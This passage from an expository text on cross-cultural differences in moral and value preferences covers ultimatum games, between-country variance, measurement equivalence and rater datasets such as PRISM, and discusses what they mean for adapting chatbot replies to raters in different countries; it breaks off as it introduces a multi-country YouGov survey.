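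Winking and Koster also describe research by Sorokowski and colleagues among the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five, the reverse of the usual answer to Switch. The likely reason is that the dead man's relatives would try to avenge him. If so, the Yali were counting the deaths that revenge could cause, which the dilemma left out, rather than putting a rule against killing above the number of lives saved, as a psychologist might assume from their answers.

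### The ultimatum game

Respondents to moral dilemmas have no money at stake, whereas the ultimatum game uses real money. The experimenter gives one player a sum, and that player offers a share to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. If both players care only about money and play once, the second should accept any amount above zero, so the first should offer as little as possible. University students in industrial countries usually offer 40% to 50% instead, and they often refuse offers below 20%.

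Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who later worked on the Moral Machine, organised the game with a team of anthropologists and economists in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. The sums at stake were usually worth at least a day's wages. The team's first results, published in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), showed average offers ranging from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The selfish model did not predict people's behaviour in any of the 15 societies.

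Responders differed as well. Machiguenga players refused only one offer, although most offers they received were below 30%. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues linked this to local gift-giving customs, under which accepting a large unrequested gift creates an obligation to the giver.

An offer can reflect the first player's guess about what the second will accept, as well as generosity. Suppose that responders accept an offer of 20 out of 100 with probability 0.6 and an offer of 40 with probability 0.95. A selfish player expects to keep 0.6 × 80 = 48 from the low offer and 0.95 × 60 = 57 from the high one, so makes the fairer offer. A range from 26% to 58% may reflect different ideas of fairness, different expectations about refusal, or both.

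### Markets as a cause of character

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people relied on buying and selling and by how much they gained from working with people outside their families. Offers rose with both, and together the two rankings accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. Machiguenga families, for example, produce most of what they need on their own, while a Lamalera whaling boat needs a crew of a dozen or so, who share the catch by elaborate rules.

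This explanation has the form Mill wanted. It assumes that people everywhere respond to unfamiliar situations with habits they formed in familiar ones. Researchers can then deduce how people should behave from circumstances that vary between societies, such as regular dealings with strangers, and so predict the result for a society nobody has visited. The explanation also corrects the mistake Mill saw in the English economists, who took the habits of a commercial country for human nature. But those economists overestimated how competitive people are, while on Henrich's account commerce also teaches people to treat strangers fairly.

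The correlation does not prove the explanation. The sample has only fifteen societies, and places with more trade also tend to have more schools, churches and police, any of which could teach people to share equally with strangers. Causation may also run the other way, since traders prefer to deal with people who already treat strangers fairly. Neighbouring societies such as the Au and the Gnau share customs and ancestors, so they are not two fully independent cases. Researchers who tried ten unrelated descriptions of the societies would have a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test by luck. Two rankings that explain as much as 68% of the variation are unlikely to be such a fluke, but the team made the rankings by its own judgment.

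Within a society, how much a person took part in the market did not predict that person's offer. This fits badly with the simplest version of the theory, in which trading teaches fairness directly, because the villagers who traded most should then have offered most. Defenders can reply that trade changes a community's norms, which everyone then follows, including people who don't trade. That is plausible, but it is a different causal explanation. It implies that moving a Machiguenga family to a market town could change the family's offers before they had sold anything.

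In a second round of games, published in 2010, Henrich and a larger team measured market integration by the share of its food that a household bought, instead of using the ranking. Offers again rose with market integration. They also rose with membership of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity, so several causes may be mixed together. A stronger test would follow several communities before and after a road connects them to a market, and compare them with similar communities that don't yet have a road.

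### Shared direction and reversal

The evidence for a shared direction of preference is strongest for narrow comparisons. People in every region studied object more to a sacrifice that requires personal force. The order of the three trolley cases held in all 42 countries, although the Nicaraguan ratings suggest that this order may weaken in places with few internet users. Preferences for sparing humans and larger numbers in the Moral Machine experiment probably share a direction across societies too. The preference for sparing the young varied more in strength and depended more on the forced choice.

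Offers in the ultimatum game differ mainly in size. Players in all 15 societies gave away more than the selfish model predicts, but some societies gave more than twice as much as others. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, sharing with an anonymous partner is at best a functional universal. The direction does differ when offers are compared with an even split, since on average the Machiguenga kept most of the money and the Lamalera gave most of it away.

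Reversals appear when people judge particular cases. The Yali refused a sacrifice that most people elsewhere accept, the Au and Gnau turned down large sums that nearly anyone else would take, and countries probably split over whether to push the man off the bridge. A universalist could accept the explanations for two of these reversals. People in Ohio might also leave the switch alone if the victim's brothers would retaliate, or refuse money that left them indebted to a stranger. But nobody could have predicted the Yali answers from choices in Ohio without knowing about the feuds.

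## Differences between countries and differences within them

The Yali answers show that one population can reverse a preference found nearly everywhere else, but a few such cases don't show how much of the variation in human preferences is between countries. Researchers measure this with the between-country share, which is the variance of the country averages divided by the variance among all individuals. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The share would be 0% if every country had the same average, and 100% if countries differed but everyone within each country agreed.

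For the grief replies, if each choice of the spiritual reply counts as 1 and each choice of the secular reply counts as 0, the two populations' averages are 0.80 and 0.30. If the populations are equally large, the overall average is 0.55. Each population's average is 0.25 from the overall average, so the variance of the averages is 0.25², or 0.0625. The total variance of a two-way choice with an average of 0.55 is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. The between-country share is therefore 0.0625/0.2475, or about 25%. The other three quarters of the variation is between people in the same population, even with a gap of 50 percentage points between the two populations.

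The share is also a poor guide to whether majorities agree:

| Choose the spiritual reply in each population | Between-country share | Majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 25% | Opposed |
| 95% and 60% | 18% | Agree |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | Opposed |

### Estimates from surveys

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) analysed interviews with 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup drew a representative sample in each country. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, then varied the sums, which were scaled to local incomes, to find the point at which each person valued the two options equally. Other questions covered giving to good causes, taking risks, trusting people, rewarding favours and punishing unfairness.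 The money was hypothetical, but the researchers had chosen questions that predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

Differences between countries accounted for 13.5% of the variation in patience, 12.3% in altruism, 12.0% in returning favours, 9.0% in risk taking, 8.2% in trust and 7.0% in willingness to retaliate. Yet on each of the six measures, about four in five pairs of countries differed significantly at the 1% level. Both results can hold because, with 1,000 respondents per country, a gap of about 0.11 standard deviations is significant at that level but too small to notice from meeting people.

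Random errors in people's answers make the between-country shares too low. If someone gives a patient answer one day and a less patient one the next, the error adds to the variation within the country but nearly cancels out in an average of a thousand people. Researchers can correct for this by asking the same people twice and dividing the share by the correlation between the two sets of answers. Falk and colleagues report that correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are typical for single questions like theirs, which would raise a share of 10% to somewhere between 17% and 20%. A very pessimistic correlation of 0.33 would raise it to 30%. They are confident that the true share is below 50%. The correction does not remove errors that shift a whole country's answers in the same direction, such as a local habit of avoiding the ends of a scale.

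Values show a similar pattern. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) combined three datasets covering about 169,000 people: students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are false. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that belongs to a national culture, meaning one on which people agree with their compatriots and differ from foreigners.

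Some of the lowest estimates come from the surveys of IBM employees that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used to rank countries. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) note in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that Hofstede attributed only 4.2% of the variance in answers to country, and that a later reanalysis of his data put the figure between 1% and 7%. They estimated 16% to 21% from 558 studies that used his framework, but this figure is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from comparing the averages of whole samples instead of individuals.

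### The case for similarity

On figures like these, one could argue that nationality hardly matters. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, think that psychologists neglect how alike groups are. They took 22 measures from the World Values Survey, including values, trust and moral attitudes, and compared 86,272 people in 60 countries. For each pair of countries they calculated the overlap, meaning the percentage of area that the two countries' bell curves have in common. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, the overlap is

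2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z. A gap of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, still leaves an overlap of 69%. The average overlap between countries was 84%.

They also tested how people read graphs. When the averages of two groups are half a standard deviation apart, the true overlap is 80%. People who saw overlapping curves estimated the similarity at 78% on average, while people who saw a bar chart of the averages estimated it at 65%. People who learn about differences between countries mainly from bar charts will probably overestimate them.

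Hanel and colleagues found about as much variation between countries as Falk and colleagues did. The average gap between two countries in the World Values Survey data was 0.39 standard deviations. If country averages follow a bell curve, about 11% of the variation is between countries, much the same as in the survey of economic preferences. The remaining dispute is whether about 10% is a little or a lot.

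Country separated people better than income, education, age, sex or religious denomination did. Religious denominations overlapped by about 90%, and the other groups by 96% or 97%. Hanel and colleagues acknowledge that country has a relatively strong influence on variables such as values. The economic data show a similar pattern. Age, sex and self-rated skill at maths together added only about 4 percentage points to what country explained about patience, and about 8 points for risk taking. Most differences between individuals remain unexplained whichever labels researchers use.

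The 84% is also an average over very different topics, so a developer whose prompts concern sex would learn little from it. On whether abortion, homosexuality and similar matters are justifiable, the lowest overlap between two countries was 6%, with Pakistan at one end and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other.

The overlap also does not show whether majorities agree. Indians and Libyans overlapped by only 42% in their trust in science, but both averages were on the trusting side of the scale, at 6.05 and 8.92 out of 10. Two countries can also overlap a great deal while their majorities want different things.

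### What a share of 10% can do

In this example, each person has a score for how much they favour the spiritual reply. People with positive scores choose the spiritual reply, those with negative scores choose the secular one, and those with a score of zero are indifferent. The total variance is 1, and differences between countries account for 10% of it. The standard deviation of the country averages is therefore √0.1, or 0.316, and the standard deviation within each country is √0.9, or 0.949. One country has an average of 0.316 and another has an average of −0.316, so each is one between-country standard deviation from the midpoint.

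In the first country, 63% of people choose the spiritual reply, since Φ(0.316/0.949) = Φ(0.333) ≈ 0.63. In the second, 37% do. The majorities choose different replies, although the two countries' scores overlap by 74%. About one pair of countries in six would be at least this far apart.

If someone is equally likely to come from either country and you know only whether their score is above or below zero, your best guess about their country will be right 63% of the time. That is little better than the 50% you would get by tossing a coin. In this sense, nationality and preference are only weakly related.

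But people have preferences about many things. Suppose you have one person's scores on twenty matters, that the scores are unrelated within each country, and that the two countries differ as much on each matter as they do on grief. Averaging the scores divides the noise by √20, so the chance of guessing the person's country correctly rises to Φ(0.333 × √20), about 93%. If you see only which option the person chose on each matter, not how strongly they felt, the chance is about 88%.

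Real preferences are correlated, since someone who wants religious comfort will often have traditional views about marriage. If every pair of the twenty scores has a correlation of 0.2 within each country, all twenty are only as informative as about four independent scores, and the guess is right about 75% of the time. The example also assumes that you know which way the countries differ on each question. It still shows that countries can have clearly different patterns of answers even when only a small share of the variation on each question is between countries.

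### Averages of regions and groups

Defenders of national culture also argue that regional averages cluster by country, which they would not do if nations mattered little. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, tested this with World Values Survey data on 299 regions of 28 countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers had drawn borders with little regard for culture, 58 of 64 regions grouped with the rest of their own country. *On "Nationology"* (2021) argues more generally that nations account for most of the variation in values once researchers average individuals by town or region, and that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups add almost nothing to the explanation.

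Averaging explains part of this result. If each region is a random hundred people from its country, averaging them cuts the within-country variance in the example above from 0.9 to 0.009. The between-country share among the averages is then 0.1/0.109, or 92%, even though individuals differ as much as before. The share would be lower if regions of the same country really differed from one another. If 5 percentage points of the 90% within-country variance lay between regions, it would be about 63%. The clustering is therefore evidence that regions of a country resemble each other, but it does not show that individuals do.

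Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, doubts that regions are the right unit of comparison. If a country has two ethnic groups spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the national average however much the groups differ. He compared ethnic and language groups instead, using a survey of 35 African countries. In the sub-Saharan countries where he could do this, 67% of 187 groups clustered with others from their country. All nine groups in Botswana did, but Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters.

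The change of unit does not explain all of the drop from 91% to 67%, because the second survey also covered more countries and asked mostly about democracy and government. Compatriots are judging the same government, so those questions could easily make them look alike. If so, 67% is too high. Minkov and Hofstede chose their 26 questions by trial and error, and if they kept the ones that separated nations best, their 91% is also too high.

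The economic data suggest that the size of regional differences, relative to national ones, depends on the preference. When Falk and colleagues replaced countries with smaller regions in their statistical model, the share of variation it explained rose from 17% to 21% for patience, and from 13% to 22% for returning favours. Some of each rise is due to chance, but in a sample this size, even a thousand regions would add little more than 1 point by chance. Regional differences are therefore small compared with national ones for patience, but nearly as large for returning favours.

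The estimate of 16% to 21% by Taras and colleagues is lower than the clustering of regions would suggest. They too compared averages, which should have cancelled most of the noise in individual answers and left a high share for country. The estimate is probably low because the samples in their 558 studies came from particular groups, such as students, clerks or managers, surveyed in different decades with different questionnaires, whereas a region contains people of all kinds. Seven broad categories of occupation accounted for about half the variance in how far samples accepted inequality of power, well above the share for country. For competitiveness, however, country accounted for more of the variance than occupation did (18.5% against 12.8%).

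Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Their evidence consists of sample averages, so it does not establish this for individual lawyers. But it matters for recruiting raters, who are seldom a cross-section of their country. If a developer hires software engineers in one country and farm workers in another, much of the apparent national difference may come from their jobs.

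Some apparent effects of nationality may also come from circumstances that vary within nations. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* analysed answers from 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia and found that the regions differed in individualism much as nations do, and that these differences were associated with wealth, among other factors. Mill would have expected this if wealth shapes character by the same laws everywhere. But it is only a correlation, and people with individualistic values may move to richer regions.

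### Cultural distance

The between-country share describes a whole set of countries at once, whereas a developer with raters in the United States needs to know how much Americans differ from the people who will use the system. Michael Muthukrishna, Adrian Bell and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of this in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*. They applied the fixation index, which geneticists use to compare populations, to answers in the World Values Survey. For one question with two possible answers and two populations of equal size, the index is the same as the calculation at the start of this section, so the populations judging the grief replies are 0.25 apart. The researchers combined many questions to calculate each country's distance from the United States and from China. Although the index comes from genetics, a difference in survey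 answers measured this way does not imply that the difference is inherited.

They also found that regions of the United States are relatively similar to one another. Recruiting raters from more American states is therefore unlikely to reproduce the variety found abroad.

However, cultural distance measures how much two countries differ, not in which direction. If 50% of Americans choose the spiritual reply, a country at 80% and another at 20% are both about 0.10 from the United States, but they are 0.36 from each other. A developer who adjusted the chatbot the same way for both would make it worse for one. Combining questions also hides differences between topics, as the averages for trust in science and sexual morality do. Cultural distance is more useful for deciding where to collect new data than for predicting what the data will contain.

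### From averages to individuals

A country's average is a poor guide to what any one of its citizens prefers. In the country where 63% choose the spiritual reply, assuming that a given person wants it will be wrong 37% of the time. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating a group's average as a fact about its members. Hofstede told critics that his model suited only comparisons between nations.

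A relationship between group averages also may not hold among the people within each group. In the ultimatum games, societies that traded more made higher offers, but people who traded more than others in their society did not. Similarly, if countries with more churchgoers chose the spiritual reply more often, the churchgoers might not be the ones choosing it. People who never attend church might choose it out of respect for neighbours who do. Finding out who chose it requires data that link each person's churchgoing to their own choice.

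A small between-country share also doesn't mean that one pooled average will suit every country. Suppose the share is 10%, the distributions are bell-shaped as before, and 60% of all people, counting each country equally, prefer the spiritual reply. Most people will still prefer the secular reply in about 21% of countries. That figure rises to about 35% if the overall majority is only 55%, and falls to about 5% if it is 70%. A developer can therefore rely on a pooled average more safely when the overall majority is large.

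In a country where only 37% of people want the spiritual reply, a developer who follows the worldwide majority and gives everyone that reply gives 63% of them a reply they don't want. Following the national majority instead reduces this to 37%. Knowing more about the country would not identify the people in that 37%.

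## Whether the same rating means the same thing everywhere

Estimates of how much countries differ assume that people who give the same answer mean the same thing by it. When raters score replies from 0 to 100, two populations can agree completely about the replies and still give different scores.

Suppose raters in both populations privately score each reply from 0 to 10, and all of them give the spiritual reply to the grief message an 8 and the secular reply a 6. Raters in the first population report their private score multiplied by 10. Raters in the second avoid both ends of the rating scale, so they report 20 plus 5 times their private score.

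| | Spiritual reply | Secular reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in both populations | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Rating in the first population | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Rating in the second population | 60 | 50 | 10 |

A developer who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that the first population likes the spiritual reply much more and cares twice as much about the choice. The scales can also hide a real difference. If raters in the second population thought the secular reply deserved 8, they would rate it 60, the same as the first population, despite thinking better of it than the first population does.

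### Three levels of equivalence

Measurement equivalence is the condition that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in each group compared. Researchers usually test for it with several questions about one attitude. The model that Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) describe in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review of these tests, is in words

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

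The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero, and the loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. In the example above, the intercepts are 0 and 20, and the loadings are 10 and 5.

Suppose a survey measures how religious people are by asking whether prayer comforts them, whether they want God mentioned at funerals and whether faith makes death easier to accept. The three usual levels of equivalence permit different comparisons:

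| Level | What is the same in each group | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural (same structure) | The three answers reflect one attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric (same loadings) | A given rise in religiousness also raises each answer by the same amount | Relationships, such as how much religiousness rises with age |
| Scalar (same intercepts too) | Equally religious people also give the same answers on average | Average religiousness |

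Researchers first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then require the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts as well. If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, the data fail the test at that level. Leitgöb and colleagues say that survey data rarely pass in full, and that many researchers settle for two questions that pass. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the methodologist Maksim Rudnev recalls that when he tried to test a well-known index of self-expression values, the groups differed so much that his models never reached a solution.

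Passing the test doesn't guarantee that ratings mean the same thing across populations either. If the three questions have equal loadings and people in one population add the same amount to every answer, the whole increase will appear in the model as greater religiousness.

### Sources of false difference and false similarity

A habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content can have this effect. Researchers can detect it by including reversed statements, such as "Prayer does nothing for me", since someone who agrees with both a statement and its reverse is probably not reporting a belief. Other people favour the ends of the scale, which exaggerates the gaps between their answers, and some favour the middle, which shrinks those gaps.

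People also rate themselves against those around them, as the personality scores suggested. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) named this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic than North Americans, but people's self-ratings did not show this. The expected difference grew when the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with. Raters may likewise judge chatbots against the ones they know. Someone whose language has had only clumsy chatbots might give 80 to a reply that an English speaker, used to better ones, would give 60.

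Translation can create differences by changing a question, but correcting for this can hide real ones. Researchers typically translate a questionnaire and then drop the questions that fail equivalence tests. In *Measurement Invariance*, Boehnke asks whether this practice imposes Western assumptions on the rest of the world, and proposes ways to keep local questions. In a survey about grief, a question about the gathering on the fortieth day after a death would make little sense in many countries. Dropping it would make the scale more comparable, but would remove part of what distinguishes the countries that hold such gatherings.

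Finally, people may give the answer they expect others to approve of. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with an online questionnaire. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, expected reported trust to fall in those countries because respondents had no interviewer to impress. Bratt used the switch to online questionnaires to check whether equivalence tests would detect a known problem, and concluded that data can pass the tests without being equivalent. Raters of chatbots usually work without an interviewer, but they may still try to please the company that pays them.

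### Whether failed tests matter

The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart thought that methodologists made too much of failed tests. In *Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert et al., 2023), they and their colleagues argue that many failures come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 0 to 10, a group with an average of 5 can have a standard deviation as high as 5, but a group with an average of 9.5 cannot have one above about 2.2. Answers that hardly vary cannot vary together much, so a very religious country may show low loadings even if its people understand the questions the same way everyone else does.

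Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge an index by whether it relates to other facts as theory predicts, for instance whether countries with high scores for religiousness also have high church attendance. They add that the answers in an index need not correlate. Bratt gives the example of alcohol, where adding up units of beer and wine gives a sensible total even if beer drinkers seldom drink wine. Finally, Welzel and colleagues argue that individual errors mostly cancel out in the averages used to compare countries.

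Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) defend the tests in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They point out that models for ordered answer categories can handle answers bunched at one end of a scale. They also object that checking scores against outside facts assumes the scores are comparable. If people in poor countries tended to use the top of every scale, their ratings of anything would correlate with poverty, whatever they thought. This objection is strong, but the check still has some value because an index that measured nothing would usually fail it.

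Averaging would not remove the false difference between the two populations' ratings of the spiritual reply, however many raters took part. Bratt notes that Meuleman and colleagues do not address the argument about averages, and tests it on answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. The data failed the scalar test across countries, yet simple country averages correlated at 0.98 or more with scores adjusted for unequal loadings and intercepts, so the adjustment would seldom change a country's rank. However, a national habit of answering high could raise both sets of scores, because they come from the same answers. The simple averages also made the results look more certain than the adjusted scores did.

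How strict to be depends partly on the purpose. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the tests to concerns about fairness when institutions select individuals, and think the tests rarely suit comparisons between cultures. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their article, agrees that passing the tests should not be a precondition for comparison, but questions the article's reliance on correlations with outside measures. Someone who only wants to rank countries by trust can tolerate much error in individual answers, but a developer adapting a chatbot to each user cannot, because one person's ratings may be the only evidence available.

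### Choosing between two replies

Asking raters to choose between two replies removes many of these scale effects. In the example, everyone in both populations prefers the spiritual reply, so everyone chooses it. A rater's habit of giving high or middling ratings affects both replies alike, and so does the rater's standard of comparison. Developers who already have ratings can get much the same benefit by recording only which reply each rater scored higher, but they lose information about how strong each preference is, since ratings of 80 and 60 count the same as 51 and 50. Developers can ask raters whether the better reply is "slightly" or "much" better, but raters may differ in how they use those words.

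Careless raters can still distort choices. Suppose that 80% of attentive raters in both populations choose the spiritual reply, but 40% of all raters in the second population click at random. The share of that population choosing the spiritual reply falls to 68%, and the difference between the two replies' Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If the careless raters instead always pick the first reply, and the secular one always comes first, only a minority (48%) choose the spiritual reply. Shuffling the replies prevents this reversal, but the share still falls to about 68%.

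Asking raters to choose between replies also doesn't ensure that they understand the prompt in the same way. "I'm struggling with a loss" could refer to a death or a failed business, and a translator may have to use a word that fits only one of them. If the translation suggests a financial loss, raters may reject the spiritual reply for reasons unrelated to how they would want to be consoled. Raters may also understand the task differently. One might choose the reply they would like to receive, and another the reply that people around them would consider proper. Their choice also depends on which other reply they are offered.

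### Personal choice and perceived norm

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked about personal choice and social expectation separately. They recruited 200 people in five countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read seven of 63 scenarios in which somebody's own wish conflicts with a local custom. In an example from their materials, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom expects, or leave some food on the plate, as the guest prefers. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured personal preference over custom:

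| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

The country that looks least bound by custom depends on what people are asked. Brazilians were the most willing to break with custom themselves, but South Africans were the most likely to think that others would accept it. If one developer asked Brazilian raters what they would do and another asked the same raters what was appropriate, the two datasets would differ by 12 points.

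The gaps do not follow the usual ranking of countries by individualism, which places the United States far above Brazil. Borah and colleagues suggest that where the gap is negative, people may choose the polite action even when they do not think it is required. Participants who wanted to look considerate to the researchers would produce the same pattern.

These percentages are rough. If the five groups were equal, each country had about 40 people, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance, although the variation in the gap across countries was statistically significant overall. The number of answers is also unclear. The paper reports 4,098 valid judgments, but 200 people answering two questions about seven scenarios would give 2,800. The instructions told participants which option followed the local expectation, which partly answered the second question for them. Many scenarios were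 set abroad, so people were often guessing about other countries' customs. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they knew when people there make exceptions.

### Giving the questionnaires to models

Developers and researchers also put survey questions to trained models to find out whose values the answers resemble. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how stable such results are by giving five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. It then reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the answer in words instead of as a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Changing the format might therefore change which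 country a model seems closest to.

Direct comparison did not solve the problem. The models generally showed more extreme preferences when they compared two cover letters written to express opposite cultural values than when they rated each letter separately. Borah and colleagues found that a small model, OLMo-2-7B, was also sensitive to the order of two options. When they asked what it would personally do, it chose the customary action 42% of the time if that option came first and 88% if it came second.

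Models can also appear to agree with a country by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered on behalf of different countries, their answers were all near the middle of the scale. Such a model will look well aligned with any country whose real average is near the middle, even if nothing in its answers is specific to that country.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. The original questions forced the model to favour one country over another. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison between the 11 countries. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared. Bigman and Gray raised a similar objection to the Moral Machine, finding that most people chose equal treatment when given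 that option.

Khan and colleagues think the ranking is largely a product of the question. But the neutral answer may itself be a product of training, since developers have good reason to teach a model to call all lives equal. A hospital that used a model to decide which of two patients to treat first would need to know how the model chooses when it cannot answer "No preference".

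## What recent datasets show about raters in different countries

Questions in value surveys are usually about God, work or trust, so the answers are weak evidence about which chatbot replies people will choose. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both survey answers and ratings of chatbot replies from the same 1,500 people. Participants first answered questions about themselves and about how they wanted AI systems to behave. Together, they then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each, the participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest.

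The team asked each participant to have two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. It set no rubric for judging the replies.

### How much depends on who is asked

People from different backgrounds talked about somewhat different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. They found that 11% of the associations were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. But the overlap was large. Seven religious and seven irreligious people asked in nearly the same words whether God exists, and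 people who sent equivalent messages still disagreed about the replies.

The ranking of the models also changed with the raters. Among the small models, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher with African participants than it did overall, and LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower with Asian participants. Some of this is noise, since the team found that even random samples of 100 people put different top-ten models first.

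In their last analysis, Kirk and colleagues simulated a developer choosing one model for everyone. They had a group of American participants pick the model it rated highest on average, then checked how others had rated that model. Groups of 10 picked poorly rated models more often than groups of 100. When only men picked, everyone else tended to be worse off. When 100 white people picked, the American sample as a whole seemed to do slightly better than with a representative 100, but its non-white members did worse. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have approved of the all-white panel. Even the most popular model was an American participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer, so no single model would have given most people their favourite.

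PRISM is much less informative about nations. Its participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. The United States and the United Kingdom each had a sample of at least 300 people, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves at most about 900 people for the 33 other countries where the team recruited, or 27 per country on average. With 27 raters each, two countries whose people have identical preferences could easily show 60% and 40% support for the same answer by chance.

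Combining countries into regions gives larger groups but misleading labels, since 94% of the "Middle East" group came from Israel. Participants all had to be fluent in English, and they chose their own topics, so a model may have done badly in one region because people there asked it harder questions. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduced a later dataset on values in different countries, PRISM is too small and too Western to train a separate version of a model for each country. PRISM records both where people were born and where they live, so researchers could in principle use it to test Mill's prediction about people who move, but the number of migrants from any one country would be even smaller.

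### What people mean by truthfulness

PRISM's questionnaire also asked participants to write two to five sentences instructing an AI system how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) recorded which values participants asked for in each of the 1,500 answers, using a list based on Schwartz's theory. Truthfulness was the most common at 49%, followed by helpfulness and friendliness, which they counted together, at 23%.

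Most people who wanted truthfulness simply used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant had different ideas of how a chatbot should arrive at the truth:

- Some wanted it to present every side and let them decide.
- Some wanted it to rely on reputable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group trusted procedures, such as peer review or fact-checking.
- Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

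These instructions can require opposite replies. If most experts agree that a vaccine is safe, a chatbot that follows the consensus will say it is safe, while one that presents every side may give the dissenters equal space. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

People in all four groups would object to invented book titles, which were among the errors Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found when they checked a sample of 50 conversations. So they go too far in concluding that the apparent consensus on truthfulness is an illusion. Disagreement about truthfulness matters mainly where sources conflict or people distrust the experts.

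The same check showed that people who want the truth may still reward falsehoods. Twelve of the replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the reply with the most mistakes. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but it happens because raters who ask about something they don't know often cannot tell which reply is right.

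The 49% figure also doesn't measure how many people care about truth, because answers averaged 40 words and people may leave out anything they take for granted. Deciding which values an answer expressed was difficult too. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement with the first was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

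Participants wanted opposite things on some matters. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the system will say, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Some described these limits as censorship, while others described them as protection from harm.

### Fifteen thousand people and sixty prompts

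Because PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, few of them judged the same replies. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a survey they ran alongside Community Alignment and presented with it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region.

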